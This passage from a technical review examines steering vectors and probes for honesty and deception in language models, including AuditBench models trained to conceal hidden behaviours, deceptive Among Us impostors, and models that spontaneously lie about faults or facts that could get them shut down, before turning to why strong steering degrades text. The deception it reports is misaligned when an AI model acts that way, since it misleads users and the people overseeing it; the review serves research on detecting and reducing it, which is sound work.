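| AuditBench: hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% (both rules) | 83–91% (both rules) |
| Misaligned model: honest answers on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Among Us is a game in which two impostors win by lying to the rest of the crew. The researchers steered only the impostors, so a higher win rate for the crew suggests that the impostors were revealing their role. AuditBench is a set of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. An investigating model tries to uncover that behaviour. Training on risky financial advice had made many of the misaligned model's other answers harmful too. The vector came from the original model but still worked after this training had changed the weights.

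These results strongly support the first requirement. The Among Us prompts don't end with an instruction to deflect questions about a code review, and the AuditBench models conceal their behaviour because of training.

The other requirements are less clearly met. The comparisons are with the unsteered model, so they don't show how much steering with a random vector would have changed the results. The target rule also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 16 points, to 65.8%. An impostor that reasons worse would lose more games, so the crew's 95% win rate may partly reflect bad play. The mirror rule lowered MMLU by only about 3 points and still raised the crew's win rate to 80%, so it provides better evidence that steering increased honesty.

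Steering also reduced the misaligned model's share of misaligned answers, from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target rule and to 20.8% with the mirror rule. A vector that isolated honesty would have had this effect only if dishonesty had caused those answers, so the vector may contain a more general direction for good behaviour.

Honesty steering had looked much weaker in earlier tests. In 2025, Rowan Wang and other researchers at Anthropic tested ways of making dishonest models honest. Herbster and colleagues report that steering there reduced dishonesty on MASK by only about 15%, compared with 60% for the new vector. Training the models to be honest worked better, raising honesty from 27% to 65% according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary published by DAIR.AI.

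Herbster and colleagues reply that much of the gap comes from the quality of the training pairs and the choice of layer. Their results lend this some support. Steering every token with a fixed coefficient scored 77.1% on MASK, between the scores of the two selective rules, so those rules can't explain most of the improvement there. Steering with AuditBench's original honesty vector uncovered 35–39% of the hidden behaviours, fewer than an investigator found without steering. Steering with the new vector uncovered more than twice as many in the same models.

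But the new vector differed from the old one in several ways at once. Running the old training pairs through the new layer sweep would show how much each change contributed. Until someone does that, the reply is plausible but unproven, and the weak results are still a good reason to expect little from an untuned honesty vector.

### Does the vector encode obedience?

Most deception vectors come from prompts that tell the model to lie. Glover, in *Caught and Corrected* (2026), points out that such a vector may encode compliance with the instruction to lie. It could then miss deception that a model chooses for itself, which is the kind that matters most in practice.

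Natarajan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the role of a Boeing spokesperson, told it to protect the company's reputation, and asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model told the truth, but a probe trained on honest and deceptive personas flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying. A probe trained on prompts about overt lies classified the same answer as honest.

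Adding an instructed vector to a spontaneous scenario can't show whether the vector isolates deception. If the vector represented "I have been told to lie", adding it would act like an order, and a model that follows instructions would lie. The steered QwQ-32B reasoned in this way about Nestlé. Subtracting the vector is hardly more informative. The pairs contrast an order to lie with an order to be honest, so subtraction could act like an order to be honest.

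Vectors built from scenarios that never tell the model to lie provide a better test. The spontaneous vector was built this way, so it can't encode obedience to the word "lie". When Luikham subtracted it from a model instructed to fabricate, the model's fabrication score fell from 91.0 to 37.8. Random vectors left the score between 82.7 and 92.3.

Glover built a larger test around the same idea, using three Gemma models and Llama-3.3-70B. In each of 48 scenarios, the model discovered an awkward fact and then had to answer a question about it. The scenarios involved selling a faulty product, reporting the model's own failure, or revealing something that could get the model switched off. Glover didn't instruct the models to lie, but all four often did. A judge model graded about 6,900 answers, and Glover took the difference between the average activations for honest and deceptive answers.

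Glover then added an explicit order to hide the problem, so the model had to disobey to be honest. Without steering, at most 7% of the answers were honest. Adding the vector in the honest direction raised this to 77%, 89% and 99% in the Gemma models, from smallest to largest, and to 88% in Llama. A written request for honesty, placed after the order, produced honest answers only 1% to 11% of the time.

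The vector could detect deception at 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but could steer at only 3 to 9. In the smallest model, steering worked at a strength of 1.2, but at 2.0 the answers became loops of phrases such as "I need to cover it."

Glover's experiment shows that a vector can change deception without having learned to obey an order to lie. It doesn't show that the vector is specific to deception. Glover reports no random vectors for steering, and three other explanations remain possible:

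- The vector may make the model less obedient in general. Adding a harmless order, such as to answer in French, would test this.
- The vector may encode admitting bad news, since all the hidden facts were unwelcome. The truth in one scenario was that a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered model said that it "degrades completely" and is "unfixable". The judge rated this as free of deception, although it exaggerates the defect. A scenario about an antiques dealer who hides from a seller that a vase is valuable would separate honesty from pessimism.
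- The choice of vector may have helped. Glover tried four in each model, and the one that worked best wasn't always the same.

The compliance objection therefore does not fully explain deception vectors, but it may be right about part of what an instructed vector contains, as the Boeing example suggests.

### One kind of deception or several

Even a vector free of these confounds might capture only one kind of deception. On a Tuesday, the clerk could lie and say "nine", or could truthfully say that trains run until midnight on Saturdays. Both answers mislead the traveller, but a model may represent them differently.

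Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and tested them on ten datasets. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, where guessing gives 0.5, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Picking the best type of probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though this choice used the test results.

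The probes fell into groups that tended to score the same answers similarly. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores. Those for bluffs, concealment, partial truths, overt lies, impersonation and lying under pressure formed a looser group. The probe for counterfeiting scored answers differently from the rest. This suggests that there is more than one kind of deception, but fewer than 16.

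The types were not cleanly separate, however. Natarajan and colleagues also made a test set for each type. The matching probe was among the best three on only 8 of the 16 test sets, and many probes easily detected some of the types. The researchers infer that the probes partly share a general signal of deceptive intent. They didn't steer with any of the probes' directions.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) found stronger evidence for a shared signal. It trained probes only on statements that contradicted information in the prompt, then tested them on false statements models made about themselves, such as denying a hidden goal. In every model but the smallest, all four kinds of probe reached an AUC of at least 0.98. A probe can therefore transfer between quite different kinds of lie, although both kinds here were outright false statements.

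Steering experiments have given conflicting results on whether different kinds of lies can be controlled separately. Huan and colleagues built vectors for white and malicious lies, and for lies of commission and omission. They instructed their model to be cruel about a slightly burnt cake. It called the cake divine when steered with the white-lie vector, and replied only, "It's quite an interesting flavor profile, isn't it?" when steered with the omission vector. But these answers also differ in kindness and length, so the vectors may have changed the tone as well as the type of lie.

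Glover got the opposite result with separate vectors for concealment, falsehood and minimisation. Each reduced deception, but none controlled its own type independently. The main vector was almost identical to the concealment vector, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, because the models mostly hid facts instead of inventing them.

A probe trained on ordered deception can also be better at detecting spontaneous deception than at identifying its type. Luikham trained a probe on ordered deception to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart, but it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. The best version of a simpler probe, which only had to separate honest from deceptive answers, was right 89% of the time.

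A researcher who builds a vector from false statements should also test it on misleading true statements and on silence. If the vector changes only the false statements, it is a vector for fabrication, and a model steered away from it could still mislead people by leaving things out.

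## Why strong steering makes text incoherent

A steering vector that works at a moderate coefficient usually makes the text incoherent at a higher one. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and the steered models' answers were often repetitive or strayed from the question. The usual explanation is that strong steering pushes activations off-manifold, meaning outside the region they normally occupy.

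### The off-manifold account

During training, later layers receive only the activations that earlier layers produce from text. These fill a small part of the space of possible activations, and researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, or manifold. Training directly constrains later layers' responses only for activations on or near this surface, so their predictions for activations far from it can be almost anything.

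A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, while the surface may curve. Suppose a model used two numbers per token and all its ordinary activations lay on a circle of radius 1. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to the radius, multiplied by α, leaves the activation at a distance of √(1 + α²) − 1 from the circle:

- With α = 0.1, the distance is 0.005.
- With α = 1, it is 0.41.
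- With α = 3, it is 2.16.

Increasing the push tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, moves the activation about 80 times as far from the circle. This would explain why weak steering often does little harm and strong steering does a lot. But a real model's surface has many more dimensions, and nobody knows its full shape.

### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this account into equations. They separate a model's preference for a concept from its utility, which is its ability to give a valid answer of any kind. To measure both, they take a question with two matched answers, a positive one that shows the concept and a negative one that shows its opposite. The loss of an answer is L = −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives it. They assume that each probability is a product:

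P(positive) = utility × preference for the positive answer

P(negative) = utility × preference for the negative answer

The two preferences add up to 1, so the utility is P(positive) + P(negative). Xu and colleagues express both quantities as log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

preference log-odds = L(negative) − L(positive)

utility log-odds = ln [utility / (1 − utility)]

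In the invented example of the station clerk, the timetable shows eight, the honest answer is "Eight o'clock", and the deceptive answer is "Nine o'clock".

| Steering | P(deceptive) | P(honest) | Loss, deceptive | Loss, honest | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.92 | −2.08 | −0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.92 | −0.32 |
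| Strong | 0.020 | 0.004 | 3.91 | 5.52 | 1.61 | −3.71 |

Strong steering produces the highest preference for deception but makes the deceptive answer less likely than it was without steering. Utility is low because the model now gives 97.6% of the probability to other answers.

However, utility can fall while the text stays coherent. If steering made the clerk more likely to reply "Not until nine, so relax", utility would fall even though this answer is fluent and deceptive. The losses were also measured on answers written in advance, so they don't show what the steered model would write.

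Xu and colleagues measured both quantities on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using questions about psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. They varied the strength of mean-difference vectors, vectors trained by gradient descent, and changes to the models' weights. All produced similar curves.

As the coefficient moved away from zero, preference log-odds changed almost linearly at first, then along a curve, and finally flattened out. Utility log-odds were highest near zero, declined on both sides and then levelled off. Slight steering sometimes raised utility, so the unsteered activation may not always be optimal.

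### The validity-decay curve

To explain these shapes, Xu and colleagues introduce validity, D, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how well the later layers can use an activation. They assume that it falls as the activation moves away from the surface:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / w)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the coefficient at which the straight line of steering meets the surface, w sets how far the activation can go before validity drops much, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative coefficients each have their own values of α₀, w and p, because a model may tolerate steering better in one direction than in the other. The log-odds are then:

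preference log-odds = (start + slope × α) × D(α) + constant

utility log-odds = baseline × D(α) + constant

The coefficient appears directly in the preference equation because the vector points towards the concept. The theory assumes the vector is roughly at right angles to the utility direction, so the coefficient affects utility only through D.

With invented values of α₀ = 0, w = 4 and p = 1, a preference of (−2 + α) × D and a utility of 4 × D − 3 give:

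| α | Validity | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −2.20 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.35 | −2.76 |

Doubling the coefficient from 4 to 8 further reduces utility but no longer increases the preference for the concept, because the loss of validity cancels out the effect of stronger steering.

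### What the good fits show

Xu and colleagues fitted these equations to their measurements. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that fits no better than a flat line at the average, was 0.95 or higher in 78 of 84 fits, including all 12 for mean-difference vectors. The equations therefore describe the measurements well, but a good fit is weak evidence that leaving the surface caused the decline.

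The equations could fit many other outcomes. A preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, counting both sides of zero. At large coefficients, preference keeps growing if p is below ½, levels off if p is exactly ½, and turns back if p is above ½. The equations would probably have fit well in any of these cases.

Xu and colleagues also never measured how far any activation was from the surface. They inferred validity from the outputs that validity is supposed to explain.

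A theory that does not assume normal activations lie on a surface predicts much the same decline in output quality. In the simplified model by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, cross-entropy rises as steering strength moves away from zero in either direction, even though there are no later layers that could process an unfamiliar activation badly. Normalisation can explain why the decline levels off in real transformers.

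The fitted numbers often failed to carry over to new questions. Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on one set of questions and applied them unchanged to another. For mean-difference vectors, R² on the new questions was:

| | Psychopathy | Power-seeking | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, Gemma | −0.14 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Preference, Qwen | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Utility, Gemma | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
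| Utility, Qwen | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A negative value means the curve did worse than a flat line. Fitting the curves directly to the new questions raised the worst result in this table from −0.14 to 0.89. The general shape therefore seems to be common, but the numbers fitted on one set of questions may not predict when text breaks down on another. These failures don't refute the off-manifold account, since new questions may start from a different preference, and the AxBench test sets had only eight questions per concept.

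SPLIT, a training method based on this analysis, gets good results, but they don't prove that the analysis is correct, because SPLIT trains the model to keep both answers probable regardless of what made them improbable.

### Straight and curved paths

A more direct test is to locate the surface and compare steering along it with steering across it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this for concepts with a simple known order, such as the days of the week:

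1. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded the activations at layer 28.
2. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays and months, the curve was a loop.
3. They chose two answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, and marked 50 points along the curve between them and 50 along the straight line.
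4. They replaced the model's activation with each point in turn and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be near the centre, far from every day. The curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve, probability shifted from each day to the next, but when they steered along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight lines, the combined probability of unrelated tokens was higher than that of any single correct kind of answer.

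They then measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it gives without intervention, added up along each path. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs:

| Concept | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths were on average 2.8 times as far from natural outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the output probabilities change naturally. For weekdays, the path they found matched the fitted curve (R² = 0.77) better than the straight line (R² = 0.42).

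The pattern also appeared outside these four concepts. In a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, steering along a straight path between two positions produced blurred cars, while steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill.

These experiments show that activations between two natural points can produce unnatural outputs when they are off the fitted curve. But the language tasks were very simple, with template questions, one-word answers and concepts whose order was known in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues looked only at the next token, and they leave abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy to future work. Unlike the weekdays, deception has no obvious order, so it isn't clear what curve to fit.

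The straight paths also differ from ordinary oversteering. Each path ran between two averages of natural activations, and the problems appeared between those endpoints, whereas a large coefficient pushes an activation past any natural endpoint. The results make it plausible that this is harmful, but they don't measure how far a typical steering vector pushes activations or how much of the incoherence that distance causes.

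### Moving steered activations back

If leaving the ordinary region causes incoherence, moving the activations back should make the text more fluent. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tested this in open-ended writing. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on one billion activations from web text. They used it to correct steered activations in three steps:

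1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Mix the result with random noise.
3. Remove the noise in 20 small steps, which brings the activation closer to the ordinary ones the network has learned.

The correction was tested in Llama 8B by steering along 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder and having a judge model score the text. At the same fluency, the corrected steering expressed the concept more strongly. The correction also improved steering with persona vectors for three traits, including "evil". If it had only weakened the steering, it would have made the text more fluent but the concept weaker, as a lower coefficient does.

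Two other results support the off-manifold account. Luo and colleagues steered sentiment in a smaller Llama model and found that the correction worked better when the network making it had been trained with more compute. The correction also helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, which is where the account predicts the most damage.

The correction only partly repaired the text. Luo and colleagues show examples from the evil persona in which corrected and uncorrected answers both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. The corrected answers expressed the persona more strongly, but one still rambled about "fear, agony, for the punishment they will suffer". The diffusion model processes each token separately, so it can produce an activation that is ordinary in general but wrong for the sentence it appears in.

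*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from changing the model itself. Mack and colleagues trained small transformers in which each MLP receives only a limited number of features from a fixed dictionary. This filter can discard parts of a steering vector that don't match the selected features. As steering got stronger, fluency fell more slowly than in an ordinary transformer, and the peak concept score was about 0.23 instead of 0.18. They suggest that the filter discards the off-manifold parts, but they didn't measure this. Their models were also trained on several times as much text as the ordinary ones, which may have affected the result.

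### Direction and length

Steering can move an activation out of the ordinary region by changing its direction, its length, or both. Because concepts are encoded mainly in direction, one method turns each activation towards the concept and keeps its length the same. Aparin and Gaintseva found that this can still raise perplexity when the turn is large.

How much the activation's length matters depends on how far steering rotates it. The table compares rotations of different sizes, applied to every token, with the activation either at its original length or 20% longer. The figures are averages over the models and datasets tested, and perplexity on Wikipedia text is given as a multiple of its unsteered value. The angles assume the activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector.

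| Cosine similarity | Angle turned | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Change in concept score, same length | Change in concept score, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 points | +6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 30° | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 points | +7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 44° | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 points | +4.8 points |

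Keeping the activations' length fixed made little difference at small angles. At 44 degrees, the longer activations had lower perplexity in all 70 test cases, but it was still more than 80 times its normal value, so the angle caused most of the increase. The effect on the concept had also begun to shrink by that angle. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a 44-degree turn multiplied perplexity by 453 at the original length and by 282 with the extra length.

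Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that keeping an activation's length fixed during steering leaves too little room for information other than the concept. If an activation of length 100 starts perpendicular to the concept's direction and turns 44 degrees toward it, the perpendicular part shrinks from 100 to about 72. Making the activation 20% longer raises this part to about 86.

They didn't test this explanation, and normalisation poses a problem for it, because making the whole activation longer doesn't change what the next layer receives. It does make later updates smaller relative to the activation, so updates computed from a distorted activation may do less harm, but this explanation is untested too.

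Length mattered much less in ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every token's activation. Aparin and Gaintseva found that restoring each activation to its original length afterwards barely changed the results. The argument against keeping length fixed therefore applies mainly to methods that rotate every activation to the same final angle.

Another of their results is hard to explain with the off-manifold account. They kept the activation's length and concept score fixed and rotated only the rest of it, by about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 22–23% on average, and MMLU scores fell by just over one percentage point. Perplexity rose by 15–21% for rotations towards a random direction, but by 32–43% for rotations towards the directions along which activations vary most.

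This result is surprising because a small move along a direction in which activations already vary a lot should be less likely to leave the ordinary region. The difference may not be reliable, since there were only two sets of results for each type of direction. But it suggests that steering can also do harm by overwriting what the model has computed about the text. An activation in the ordinary region can still be one that fits a different sentence, so moving a steered activation back there wouldn't necessarily restore the lost information.

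### How damage can build up during generation

Perplexity on a fixed text measures how much steering harms the model's predictions when it can't change the words in the context. When the model writes an answer, its own output becomes part of the context, so a strange word caused by steering can affect everything that follows. Attention can also pass the steered activations of earlier tokens to later ones, so a disturbance can spread even before the model produces a strange word.

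A small increase in the error rate per token can therefore affect most long answers. Suppose an unsteered model has a 0.1% chance of producing a strange word at each token, and steering raises this to 2%. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one strange word in a 100-token answer would rise from about 10% to 87%.

One error can make the next more likely. Once a text contains "singular and singularly singular", another "singular" is a reasonable prediction. If the vector also raises that word's probability at every step, the model may keep repeating it indefinitely.

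*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes this accumulation as one way steered activations drift from natural ones. It reports that the effect of steering levels off as the coefficient rises, while perplexity and repetition worsen sharply beyond the selected strength. These results show that stronger steering harms the text, but not how much of that harm accumulated from one token to the next.

Two other findings are consistent with compounding errors but don't prove that they cause the incoherence. Compounding could explain why Izawa and colleagues found incoherent writing but almost unchanged MMLU scores, since errors can't build up in a one-letter answer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found more repetition when steering pushed every token by a fixed amount than when it pushed only selected tokens, but the selective rules also changed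 the size of the push.

Even a large steering vector can do little damage to the output if it is added at only a few tokens. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tried to make Qwen3-1.7B spend less time checking its reasoning on mathematics problems. While the model reasoned, Vitenko added a vector of the same length as the activation, but only at paragraph breaks after the first 255 tokens. On GSM8K, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. If a vector of that length is perpendicular to the activation, adding it rotates the activation by 45 degrees. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations by 44 degrees at every token, perplexity rose about 80- to 150-fold.

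The comparison isn't exact, because the models, vectors and measures differ, and large changes may do less harm at paragraph breaks than in the middle of a sentence. Sparse steering also made output worse on harder problems. At full strength, the small model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems. Accuracy on these problems fell by 3 to 7 percentage points across the model sizes Vitenko tested.

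A researcher could test for compounding by steering the first 50 tokens of an answer and then removing the vector. To tell whether damage spreads through the text or through the stored activations, the researcher would continue each answer twice, once with the stored steered activations and once after the unsteered model had reprocessed the same text. If both continuations stayed incoherent, the damaged text would be enough to sustain the problem. If only the continuation with the stored activations stayed incoherent, the damage would be spreading through attention to those activations. If both recovered, the incoherence would depend mainly on continued steering.

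## Why fluent output can still miss the intended behaviour

A steered model can write clear, grammatical answers that don't show the intended behaviour, and this failure is harder to notice than incoherent text. The vector may work on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others, contain a small component that counteracts the rest, change other traits along with the intended one, or have different effects at different strengths.

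### Effects that differ between prompts

A vector with a good average effect can fail on many prompts. Suppose a deception vector raises the logit difference in favour of the deceptive answer by 3 on six questions and lowers it by 1 on the other four. The average change is (6 × 3 − 4 × 1)/10 = 1.4, which looks like a success, although the vector shifted the model towards the honest answer on 40% of the questions. A shift opposite to the one intended is called anti-steering.

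*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured how fast the logit difference rises with the steering coefficient on each multiple-choice question. The rate varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, partly because of irrelevant details such as which answer position or token stood for the behaviour. It was often negative, meaning that steering made the model favour the intended behaviour less. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of inputs with this reversed effect in the 2024 results at 30–50%.

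Vectors also transferred better to a new prompt if the model already behaved similarly there and in the original setting. Tan and colleagues point out that this limits the method, because researchers usually steer a model towards behaviour that it doesn't normally show. By contrast, Im and Li's mean-difference vectors were counterproductive when the model already preferred the intended answer.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun, who also led the study of steered summaries, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the contrast pairs. He computed mean-difference vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about personality and assistant behaviour. Two properties of the training activations predicted how reliably a vector would work.

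One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the vector v and the difference dᵢ for each pair:

agreement = (1/N) × Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

The other is separability, which compares the distance between the positive and negative activations along the vector with their spread:

separability = (positive average − negative average) / typical standard deviation

The four pairs from the small example in the section on computing the vector would score badly on both measures. Two of the differences are (6, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the mean difference (2, 0). The other two are (−2, −4), with a similarity of −0.45, so the agreement is only 0.19. Along the vector, the honest answers average 2.5 and the deceptive ones 4.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 in each group. The separability is therefore just under 1, and the groups overlap heavily. Yet the vector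 is exactly right, because the differences in length happen to cancel. Low agreement is a reason to inspect the pairs, but it doesn't prove the vector is bad.

Rewriting the prompts may not help much. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that they gave vectors pointing in different directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors performed about equally well. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. By contrast, Natarajan and colleagues found that the scores of deception probes depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

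Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is a correlation in one older model, and noisy pairs would also lower both measures. But both take little compute, since they use only the activations that the researcher has already recorded to make the vector.

### A small harmful component

Anti-steering could also come from a small part of the vector that has an outsized effect. To look for such a part, Azizi and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in the steering vector. They chose a target word that would begin the desired answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. For sycophancy, they wanted the model to disagree honestly with a user's misconception, so one of the target words was "Actually". The loss is then:

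L = −ln P(target word)

If the researcher moves the vector a small distance s in some direction, the curvature λ in that direction contributes about ½ × λ × s² to the change in the loss. With s = 0.1, this is 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, contains the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and Azizi and colleagues call those with the highest curvature sharp.

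An analysis of the Hessian suggests why sharp directions would cause anti-steering. Along these directions, the later layers turn a small change in the activation into a large change in the logits. Which logits rise or fall depends on the rest of the text, so the same change can strengthen the intended behaviour on one prompt and weaken it on another.

They removed the sharp part of a vector in three steps:

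1. Compute the mean difference v from 20 contrast pairs.
2. Estimate the 15 sharpest directions, e₁ to e₁₅, using 12 other prompts. This takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor.
3. Subtract the part of v that lies along each of them:

cleaned vector = v − Σ (v · eᵢ) × eᵢ

The removed part made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. Even at 5%, the cleaned vector is 97.5% as long as the original and points within 13 degrees of it. But a random vector would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in 15 of the roughly 4,000 directions in these models, so the steering vectors overlapped with the sharp directions more than chance would explain.

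Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they steered with the sharp part alone, an opposing word was more probable than the target word on 60–88% of inputs for sentiment and 53–100% for sycophancy, depending on the model and layer. Random directions gave 60–86% in most conditions, which makes these rates less striking. The score also compares the two words only under steering, so it partly reflects which word the model preferred before steering.

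Whole answers written by the models provide better evidence than shorter texts. In these answers, the sharp part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all nine sentiment conditions and nine of the ten sycophancy conditions. Removing it from the full vector improved the results in all 25 conditions tested, including these 19. In one layer of Mistral-7B, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

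The gains on sycophancy were more modest. The original vectors made the models less honest about misconceptions, the opposite of the intended effect, and removing the sharp part only reduced this loss. The cleaned vector did better in eight of ten conditions than the original with its sign reversed, which would be a simpler repair. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing five directions worked best for sycophancy, and removing 25 made the results worse.

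The sharp part may look more important than it is, for two reasons. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from 20 pairs, while Hao and colleagues' vectors kept improving up to 80 to 100 pairs, so more pairs might have averaged away some of the sharp part. Some of the original vectors had probably also damaged the text. With a coefficient of 3, steering changed Llama's next-token probabilities enormously, and removing a component with 2.6% of the squared length made this change three to four times smaller. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from repairing broken text rather than from correcting the behaviour of text that was already fluent.

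### Changes in other traits

A vector can also produce the intended behaviour and change others along with it. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as *SteeringControl*, call this entanglement. They steer a model on one target, then measure how far its scores move on all the datasets that have nothing to do with that target:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

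Suppose a vector meant to reduce hallucination raises one unrelated score by 6 points, lowers another by 8 and leaves a third unchanged. The average change is less than one point, but the entanglement is √((36 + 64 + 0)/3), or about 5.8. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling, but it also makes random variation in the scores count as entanglement, so a random-vector control is useful here too.

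Siu and colleagues used five methods to steer harmfulness, hallucination and bias in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested the steered models on 17 datasets. Whichever behaviour they steered, the largest unintended changes were in social behaviour, such as sycophancy and claiming human traits, and in moral and political judgments. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2%, so a researcher who checked only capability benchmarks would have missed most of the side effects.

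The side effects were also hard to predict. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the prompt made Gemma-2-2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B's more right-leaning. In one setting, Siu and colleagues applied the vector only to some inputs (conditional steering), which should limit side effects, but Llama still became more willing to answer harmful requests, much more biased and worse at moral questions.

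Of the three targets, hallucination is the closest to deception, and it had the worst trade-off. Siu and colleagues divided the improvement on the target by the entanglement. These are the ratios for the best of the five methods on each model:

| Target | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.04 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Bias | 7.05 | 5.46 | 8.70 |

On Gemma, the other four methods made hallucination worse. No method was best throughout, so a researcher can't avoid entanglement just by picking the right one.

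Some entanglement may be welcome, such as the drop in harmful answers when Herbster and colleagues steered a misaligned model towards honesty.

### What a model says about itself and what it does

Besides changing too much through entanglement, a vector can change too little, altering how the model describes itself but not how it acts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found this in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

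They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how many times to pump up a balloon. Going further earns more but risks a loss. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about specific risky activities. They added the same vectors at the same strengths in all four tests and took the results from the models' answer probabilities.

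The vectors came from four kinds of material. The effect of a vector is the difference between adding and subtracting it, divided by the standard deviation of that difference for random vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average. The median effects were:

| Source of the vector | Gambling tasks | Questionnaires |
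|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of vector, model and questionnaire. They didn't change behaviour in any of the 40 combinations with a gambling task. This pattern held at strengths from 0.5 to 8, so the vectors weren't simply too weak.

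Only the vectors from task instructions seemed to affect both. But one of those instructions told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the vector might just push the model towards large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues computed 12 directions for such superficial cues, including quantities and answer formats, and removed them from the vectors. After this, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the vectors from the model's own choices.

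The vectors from the model's choices kept only 7% of their effect when moved from one gambling task to the other. They may therefore represent something like turning over more cards, rather than a general preference for risk.

The directions that changed behaviour and those that changed self-report were nearly perpendicular, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them freely:

combined vector = (1 − β) × behaviour vector ± β × self-report vector

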